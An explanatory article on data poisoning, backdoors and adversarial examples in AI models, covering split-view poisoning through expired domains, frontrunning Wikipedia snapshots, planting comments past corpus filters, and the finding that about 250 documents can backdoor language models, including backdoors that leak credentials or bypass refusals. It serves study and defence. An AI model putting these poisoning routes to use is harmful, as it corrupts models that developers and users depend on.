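# Data poisoning and small image perturbations: how they distort AI models in medicine, finance and content moderation

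## How corrupted data and small input changes alter what a model does

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an AI model's training data to change the model's behaviour. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a trained model err. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates from ordinary computer security because it concerns the statistical workings of the model rather than the machines that run it. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on spam filters, road-sign detectors, face recognition, health records and language models.

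### Learning from examples

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values inside it, its parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each possible label. Nobody writes the rule that connects the two. Developers collect examples with known answers, the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the answers closely. A loss function measures the mismatch on each example: it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, a study of tampered image classifiers, write training as a search for the parameters θ that make the total loss as small as possible:

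θ* = the θ that minimises the sum of L(F(xᵢ; θ), zᵢ) over all training examples i

Here xᵢ is an example, zᵢ is its label, F(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output and L is the loss. Developers then check the finished model on validation data, examples they kept out of training.

This sum does not distinguish genuine examples from false ones, and a large neural network can fit wrong answers as readily as right ones. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which deep neural networks (models with many layers of computation) fitted completely random labels with no training error, then failed on new data.

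A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), whose examples included GPT-3, a language model, and CLIP, which relates images to text. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Yang, Han and colleagues sort current foundation models into four classes: large language models, multimodal models that take in images and text and answer in text, image generators, and video generators.

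Developers build these models in stages. The first and largest, pretraining, uses broad data, much of it from the public web. It needs no human labels because the model learns from the data itself, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. Post-training then uses sample answers and human judgements about which answers are better to turn the model into an assistant or agent. A hospital or bank may then fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further on a smaller dataset of its own. A flaw from an early stage can pass into every product built on the model.

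Such a model converts each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Inputs with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, and many multimodal models put pictures and words into one shared space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog". The model's later steps use the embedding, so an attacker who can shift it may change the output even though a person sees no difference in the picture.

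### Training data, inputs and retrieved sources

An attacker with access to the training data can add or alter individual documents, images or records, which are then called poisoned samples. Zhao and colleagues point out that deep learning datasets are too large and too mixed for anyone to inspect every item. The effect of poisoning lasts because training writes it into the model's parameters. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this persistence with attacks at the moment of use, which need a specially made input each time.

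Attacks made while a model is in use, which NIST calls evasion attacks, leave the model's parameters unchanged. The attacker alters an image, text or record that someone submits, and the model gets that one item wrong. The attacker does not need access to the developer's data but must get the model to process the altered item.

Many chatbots also search the web or a document collection, add the passages they find to the user's question and generate an answer from the combined text. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval corruption means planting false material in those sources, which can mislead the chatbot without changing the model or including any instructions. NIST describes a related attack, indirect prompt injection, in which the planted text does contain instructions. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

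Definitions of data poisoning vary. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, includes tampering with knowledge sources as well as training data, because in both cases the user may never see the original manipulation. The remedies differ, however, because deleting a false page removes it from later searches but does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

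An attacker with room for only a few samples has to choose them well, and the choice contains a second problem inside it. The developer will train on the clean data D together with the poisoned samples P, and will pick the parameters with the smallest training loss. The attacker must choose P so that precisely those parameters serve the attack. Zhao and colleagues set it out for an attacker who wants as many errors as possible:

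- Outer problem (the attacker's): choose P to maximise the loss of the model θ′ on clean validation data.
- Inner problem (the developer's): θ′ is the θ that minimises the training loss on D and P together.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that developers who train a model on poisoned data unwittingly optimise for the attacker's objective. Ordinary training solves the inner problem, fitting the model to the data, without the attacker's involvement.

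A very simple classifier makes the two levels visible. Suppose it sorts cases into two groups by a single measurement. Training consists of computing the average of each group, and a new case goes to the group with the nearer average. Each group has 100 training points. The averages are 2 and 8, so the boundary lies halfway, at 5. An attacker now adds ten points with the value 20 and labels them as members of the first group. The sums become:

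- New average of the first group: (100 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 110 = 3.64
- New boundary: (3.64 + 8) / 2 = 5.82

Cases that measure between 5 and 5.82, such as one at 5.5, used to fall in the second group and now fall in the first. All 200 clean points are still in the data with their correct labels, and the developer has made no mistake in the calculation.

Computing the averages is the inner problem, since an average is the number with the smallest total squared distance to its points. The outer problem is choosing the value of the added points, here 20. Ten points at a value v move the boundary by (v − 2)/22, so a more extreme value does more damage. At 68, the first group's average would reach 8 and the classifier could no longer tell the groups apart, but a 68 is easy to spot among single-digit measurements. An attacker could use a less conspicuous value such as 8, in the middle of the second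 group's real values, but ten points there move the boundary only to 5.27, and it takes 38 to match the shift from ten points at 20.

Real models have no such simple formula, so the attacker has to search for a harmful training point. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed how to do this in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, using a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They took an image of a handwritten digit, switched its label, and altered the image in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the loss on validation data. They updated the classifier after every step. A 7 labeled "1" gradually lost the slant of its stem and came to resemble a 1. In the runs they present, each with 100 training images, one such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

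These effects are striking for a single image, but the conditions favoured the attacker, who knew both the learning algorithm and the training data. Biggio and colleagues say that assuming the attacker knows the training data is generally unrealistic, and they treat their result as a worst case. The training set was also tiny, and results varied a good deal between runs.

### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks

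Poisoning attacks differ in the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall performance. The crudest version is label flipping, in which the attacker gives wrong labels to otherwise ordinary examples. It may require corrupting a large share of the data. NIST notes that the damage is usually large enough to show up in standard performance measures.

A targeted attack changes the model's output for a few chosen cases, or for one subgroup, and leaves the rest unchanged, so most users would notice nothing. The inner part of the two-level problem stays the same. In the outer part, the attacker chooses P so that the trained model assigns a particular case to a specific wrong class.

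A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a word, a pattern or a circumstance, is in the input. The attacker has to poison the training data and later get the trigger into an input; according to NIST, no other attack in the literature requires control of both. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and clean performance is the model's score on inputs that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor is most useful to an attacker when both are high, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that typical evaluations can then miss it.

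Gu and colleagues built the first backdoors of this kind. They copied some of the training images, added a small mark to the copies, labeled them as the attacker wanted, and trained a network on the originals and copies together. For handwritten digits, the mark was a few bright pixels in a corner, meant to make the network identify each digit as the next one up. The tampered network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for an untampered one. It gave marked digits the attacker's chosen label more than 99% of the time.

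The researchers also tested the attack on US road signs, using a sticker-sized image on a stop sign as the trigger. Three versions of the attack, each with a different sticker, made the network misclassify between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on signs without stickers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned network. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

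The averages make the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it was. In one of the three versions, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a developer who checked each class separately would have seen the drop. The attacker in these experiments also ran the entire training process, which gave them much more control than someone who can only slip samples into a dataset.

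Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when a model is adapted, which is directly relevant to foundation models. They retrained the last layers of a tampered US network on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network adapted from an untampered US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Retraining on clean data had weakened the backdoor but not removed it.

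All these poisoned images had wrong labels, which a person checking the data could notice. Clean-label poisoning instead uses samples whose labels or captions look correct to a person and hides the manipulation in the image.

Poisoning is deliberate, unlike bad data in general. NIST's taxonomy excludes inaccuracies that arise without an adversary, and both Zhao and colleagues and Hershkovitz include deliberate manipulation in their definitions. Identical errors have the same effect whatever the motive, so ten accidental typing errors with the value 20 would also move the simple classifier's boundary to 5.82. But accidental errors usually tend to scatter and partly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses errors that add up. Biggio and colleagues started their runs with one randomly chosen wrong label and found that the optimised version of that point did significantly more harm. Systematic accidental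 errors, such as those from a miscalibrated instrument that shifts every reading the same way, can come closer to the attacker's result.

### Small changes to an input

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the input attack with two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye. A network labels the first correctly but mislabels the second, which researchers call an adversarial example.

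Finding one is again an optimisation problem, but with a single level, since the parameters θ are now fixed. The attacker looks for a change δ to the input x, whose correct label is y:

maximise L(x + δ, y; θ), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel or value. Digital images commonly store brightness in 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to one level.

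Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how changes of that size can matter, starting with linear models. A linear model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score. To push the score up, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then adds a little to the score, and none of them cancel:

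change in score = ε × the sum of the absolute weights = ε × (average absolute weight) × (number of values)

A 224 by 224 pixel colour image, with three values per pixel, contains 150,528 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A typical value contributes only about 0.00004 to that total. If the model converts its score into a probability with the standard logistic curve, a change of 5.9 is enough to raise the probability from 5% to 95%.

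Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each value goes up or down by 1/255 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than under attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same contrast with handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Computed perturbations reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about 16 times as large, which left the digits barely readable to people, still allowed 51% of them to be classified correctly.

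A version of the same approach works on deep networks, even though they are not linear. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses a single calculation to find whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. With an ε of 0.25, the method increased the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, and it made a deeper network misclassify 89.4% of digits. That ε is large, but the images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

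Linearity is a less certain explanation for why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and found that it does not. The network's response changed slope more often along the direction of attack than along random directions. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do not match human perception. The sum that gives 5.9 is exact for a linear model and only a rough guide for a deep one, although it shows why a large number of pixels favours the attacker.

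The best-known defence is adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines it as choosing parameters that minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each training example. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, training on altered images cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. According to NIST, the method takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

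The calculations so far assume an attacker who can inspect the model's parameters. An attacker who cannot may build the attack on a substitute model and try it on the target. If it works there, the attack is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that this sometimes happens. Perturbed digits that always fooled one small network also fooled a second network of a different size 20.3% of the time. Digits perturbed to fool the second network fooled the first 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither network.

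### Origins

Attacks on learning systems predate current models. NIST dates adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004 and the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008 another group poisoned a spam filter with junk mail full of words from legitimate messages, which made it block more legitimate mail. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues used optimisation to choose poisoned samples for attacks on support vector machines. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013, and a separate team that included Biggio independently developed a similar method that year. Goodfellow and colleagues found a faster way to compute adversarial examples in 2014, and Gu and colleagues introduced backdoor attacks in 2017. Poisoning research has since spread to large language models and models that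 many parties train jointly, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026).

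## Expired web domains and Wikipedia snapshots as ways into training data

Most poisoning research assumes that an attacker can already place samples in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could do so, and found two ways. One uses expired web domains to swap images after a dataset's curators have collected them. The other exploits Wikipedia's schedule for publishing snapshots.

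### Split-view poisoning

Many image datasets store web addresses instead of images. LAION-5B, which the non-profit organisation LAION released in 2022, lists about five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies would raise copyright and privacy problems. To train on the dataset, users run a program that downloads whatever is at each address.

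The list stays the same while the web changes, which makes split-view poisoning possible:

1. The curators collect image addresses and captions and publish the list.
2. The owner of one of the websites stops paying the renewal fee, and the domain name lapses.
3. An attacker buys the domain and puts different images at the old addresses.
4. People who download the dataset after that receive the attacker's images with the original captions.

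The curators and later users therefore see different versions of the same dataset. The attacker does not need to know when anyone will download it, because the false images stay up for as long as the attacker keeps the domain. But the attacker cannot change the captions or add addresses to the list, and copies downloaded before the attacker took over the domain are unaffected.

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned images. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, all failed to find it. They counted it as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale, leaving out names that resellers were holding. These are six of the ten:

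| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en (part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

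The paper's text gives a slightly different range for the buyable share, 0.02% to 0.79%. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. When COYO-700M came out during the study, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it on the day of its release. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

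Buying expired domains lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download it rather than reuse old copies. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that came in. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and at least half its requests were for listed images. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they altered no one's data. A notice on each domain offered to return it to its former owner.

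They tested the effect on a model privately, using their own copy of LAION-400M. For the label "apple", for example, they picked 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains available to buy, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. They then trained a model of the same type as CLIP, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Training on the false pairs should pull that picture's embedding towards "apple". The method worked for six of ten pictures, each with its own target label. In a parallel test with ten harmless pictures, they used captions that LAION had marked as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then flagged nine of the ten as sexual or otherwise unsuitable.

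Each target required only 0.00025% of the dataset, but all twenty shared a single training run, so the whole experiment replaced about 20,000 images, or 0.005%. The attack also changed how the model classified the one picture repeated 1,000 times in its training data, which is a much narrower result than making it misclassify apples in general.

### Frontrunning Wikipedia

Wikipedia forbids automated crawling of its pages, so developers train on the complete copies it offers for download, known as snapshots or dumps. If an article contains a false sentence when the copying program reaches it, the sentence stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a moderator removes it from the live page a minute later. Random vandalism rarely affects a training set, because moderators make about half of their reversions within five minutes of the edit. In an attack called frontrunning, the attacker makes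 the edit just before the program copies the article.

The attacker therefore has to predict when that will happen. At the time of the study, the English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, and the job took nearly a day. Wikipedia published the start times, and the pace hardly varied, which gives a simple estimate:

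expected copying time = start of the new snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

If the last snapshot run reached an article 14 hours after it began, the next will probably take about 14 hours to reach it too. Wikipedia does not publish when it copied each article, but it publishes the time of every edit. An article must have been copied between the last edit included in the snapshot and the first one left out. Because the programs copy articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow that range. Carlini and colleagues estimated past copying times to within 27 minutes on average, and predicting the next snapshot usually added no more than 30 minutes of error.

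An edit can fail by coming too late for the copy or so early that a moderator removes it first. To measure the second risk, the researchers searched 18 months of edits for the phrases editors use when they undo a change. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They then combined the two risks:

share of edits that survive = the average, over all articles, of (chance that nobody reverts the edit before the copy) × (1 if the edit is in time, 0 if it is late)

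With the best timing, the result was 6.5%. This is well below 32% because the researchers assumed the copying time least favourable to the attacker in each case, using the earliest possible time to judge whether an edit came too late and the latest possible time to judge whether a moderator would have caught it.

The 6.5% figure is the average chance that a single edit gets into the snapshot. An attacker would therefore have to edit every article to poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, and Carlini and colleagues expect that rate limits and bans would prevent this. Someone who edited 100 articles could expect six or seven of the edits to get in. Hershkovitz restates the figure as 6–7% of Wikipedia's tokens, the units of text on which language models train, but the estimate concerns articles, and a poisoned article might contain just one false sentence. But an attacker could improve on these odds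 by choosing articles that few people watch or by repeating an edit after moderators remove it.

Smaller Wikipedia editions are often more exposed. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so its copying times are easier to predict. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

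The researchers considered live tests unethical, so they made no edits to Wikipedia and calculated the 6.5% figure entirely from past records. No one has tested it in practice. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the study came out.

### Content hashes and slower snapshots

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from the contents of a file. If curators publish a hash for every image, a download program can recompute each hash and discard any file whose hash doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues consider this complete protection against split-view poisoning, provided the curators compute the hashes before any attack.

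However, a hash check cannot distinguish an attack from routine maintenance. When a website resizes, crops or recompresses a picture, the file's hash changes even if the picture looks the same to a person. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the files that the researchers had from 2018. Requiring matching hashes would mean discarding the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

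Six of the ten datasets adopted content hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. According to Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but most of the popular scripts for downloading them did not check the hashes. Three more datasets came out without hashes after the study first appeared.

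The conference reviewers who accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw in those checks. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked them. Both points are fair, and the losses in CC-3M suggest that carelessness was not the only reason the checks were left out.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for much of the day. Based on the 2.5 hours moderators take on average to detect vandalism, the researchers calculated that this would protect about 89.5% of articles, as long as attackers did not use extra accounts to restore their edits. Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Waiting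 a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%, but it would delay each release, and someone would have to merge the corrections. Neither measure helps against false statements that moderators find plausible.

### Datasets and filters since 2023

Government agencies have repeated these recommendations. *AI Data Security* (May 2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, other US agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, treats both attacks as viable threats and recommends hashes along with randomised or delayed snapshots. It still describes Wikipedia's snapshots as taking place twice a month at known times.

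LAION still distributes links. It withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION (2024) then compared the hashes it had computed in March 2023, in response to the poisoning study, with lists from child-protection organisations. It removed 2,236 links and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, a list of 5.5 billion links and captions. The stricter of its two versions leaves out about 3% of the original entries, mainly sexual content. Users must share their contact details to get access, and the English part of that version had 4,269 downloads in a month in mid-2026, according to its download page. This filtering does not target poisoned images, so users who skip the hash check are as exposed to expired domains as before.

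Most text datasets instead draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the web pages themselves. Everyone who downloads a given release gets the same text, and an attacker who buys a domain afterwards cannot change it. The attacker has to put false text online before the crawl, and that text must then get through the developers' filters. Developers have no trusted original to compare the crawled text with, and the NSA guidance describes filtering at this scale as a best-effort task.

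How much gets through? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this for text that an outsider posts in the comment sections of other people's websites. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they replaced comments in stored Common Crawl pages with planted text and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The estimate has three parts:

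- 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages had comments.
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments then passed the rule-based, language and quality filters.

These multiply to about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, enough for a backdoor in some experiments, would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. None of the text planted in advertisements reached the corpus, because advertisements load separately and their text is missing from the stored page.

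The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but apparently not because of the poison, since pages with their ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The filters score the quality of a whole page and do not check for malicious passages. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%), although an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%.

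Getting text into the corpus does not guarantee a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues planted comparisons of rival brands that made up 0.1% of the training text, and their largest model's preference for the favoured brand rose by 19 percentage points. After post-training on clean data, that increase shrank to 2.6 points.

### Whether anyone has used these routes

Carlini and colleagues also searched for real attacks. They looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They found one in CC-3M, owned by a reseller showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. That was too many to inspect, so they sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. None of these domains looked malicious. The search would have missed an attack on a domain outside the sample, and it cannot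 rule out later attacks.

The 2023 team altered neither Wikipedia nor LAION, but some later accounts describe the study as an attack. Hershkovitz lists it among "real-world" poisoning cases and refers to manipulations of both, and Graf and colleagues write that the team poisoned Wikipedia. The NSA guidance bases its warning about the two routes on the same study and cites no incident in which anyone used them.

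The closest thing to an observed case involves ordinary Wikipedia edits that were not timed to a snapshot. Hershkovitz reports that investigators found more than 1,900 links to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, across 44 language editions. The links are evidence that material was placed where it could end up in training datasets. Hershkovitz also asserts that the operation poisoned the training data of models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and reports that these systems gave no warnings when asked about the network's content. The lack of warnings does not establish that the models had trained on the linked material.

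## How many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor

An attacker must get enough text into a training corpus to change the model. Researchers used to state the amount as a percentage of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they trained models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the required percentage were fixed, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they train on the most text. To poison 0.1% of a trillion tokens, an attacker would have to write a billion tokens and place them online.

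Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They found that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

### The 250-document experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had recommended as the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The smallest trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of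 text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus, each with three amounts of poison. They trained each of these 24 versions three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model output gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then randomly chosen tokens. According to Anthropic, the team chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure and appears straight after pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can only be measured reliably after further training.

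The measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln pᵢ over all N tokens)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Random tokens have a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had then visibly deteriorated.

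The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. With 250 documents, by the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the three larger ones. With 500 documents, the increase varied less across the four sizes, from about 355 to 460. The models' output stayed normal when the trigger was absent.

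The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked on both, even though the share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model. In the 600-million-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after training on about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the corpus was half, normal or double size. In the two largest models, it began to climb after 100 to 125. The number needed was therefore only roughly constant, and the larger models may have needed slightly fewer documents. The experiment does not locate the minimum, because the team tested no amount between 100 and 250.

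### Why the number could matter more than the share

Training updates a model's parameters after each batch of text. A batch that contains a poisoned document makes the model slightly more likely to produce gibberish after the trigger. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so additional clean batches may do little to undo that change. This would explain why training on 260 billion tokens gave no more protection than training on 12 billion. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

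The researchers checked the pattern in several smaller experiments. In one, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each batch contained more of them, perhaps because the model then received fewer separate updates. When batches contained only poisoned text, the attack took about four batches, or some 4,000 samples.

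Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant made by Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They then fitted a formula to the outcomes, where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could produce a different formula. Other training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

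A different backdoor needed far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands, to leak the user's credentials under a certain condition, the trigger. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common only with about 1,000 or more. Raising the poisoned share to nearly half the data did not lower that threshold. Near the threshold, chance also affected the result, and four runs with the same amounts of data but different random seeds ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents also leaked credentials without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

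Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for users with the same first name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up habits from another copy of itself through such data. A copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then fine-tuned a new copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared in the prompt, and never when it didn't.

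Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between poisoned and clean lists. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can link the German influence to the task, and the influence then doesn't appear when someone asks about another subject. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, so only the name predicts that influence. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, so neither the number nor the share alone predicts the outcome.

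A mathematical argument also suggests why dilution may protect so little. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse how far a trigger must shift an input to backdoor a classifier with a single artificial neuron when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. For a model with fixed features, the required trigger strength grows in proportion to π^(−1/2). For a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, it grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned fraction to a twentieth would then require a trigger about 4.5 times as strong against fixed features but only about 2.1 times as strong against learned ones. Because the attacker still needs a stronger trigger as the poisoned fraction falls, the theory does not predict that a strictly constant number of poisoned documents is enough.

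The percentage of training data that is poisoned is still useful for estimating general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much poisoned pretraining text worsened a model's perplexity on clean text, and found that the damage grew approximately as a power law with the poisoned share. An attacker who wants to make a model worse overall therefore still needs more poisoned text when the training set is larger.

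### Whether post-training removes a backdoor

The 72 models never went through post-training, so the main experiment does not show whether a finished assistant would keep the backdoor. Souly and colleagues list this as an open question, along with more complex behaviours. Their smaller tests suggest that later training can remove a backdoor. They took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Pythia that switched to German after a trigger, and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. These tests favoured the defender, because the researchers knew what the backdoor did and chose examples to counter it.

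Zhang and colleagues used a more standard procedure, pretraining models on 100 billion tokens and then giving them ordinary post-training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of four attacks survived post-training. These made the models produce gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt, or favour certain products or false facts. The fourth, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. The gibberish attack still worked at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, these results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage.

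Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, also removed a backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). In the preceding fine-tuning stage, poisoning about 90 of the examples that taught the model to refuse (2%) was enough to give the backdoor a success rate above 90%. After preference training on clean harmlessness data, the model's answers scored similarly with and without the trigger.

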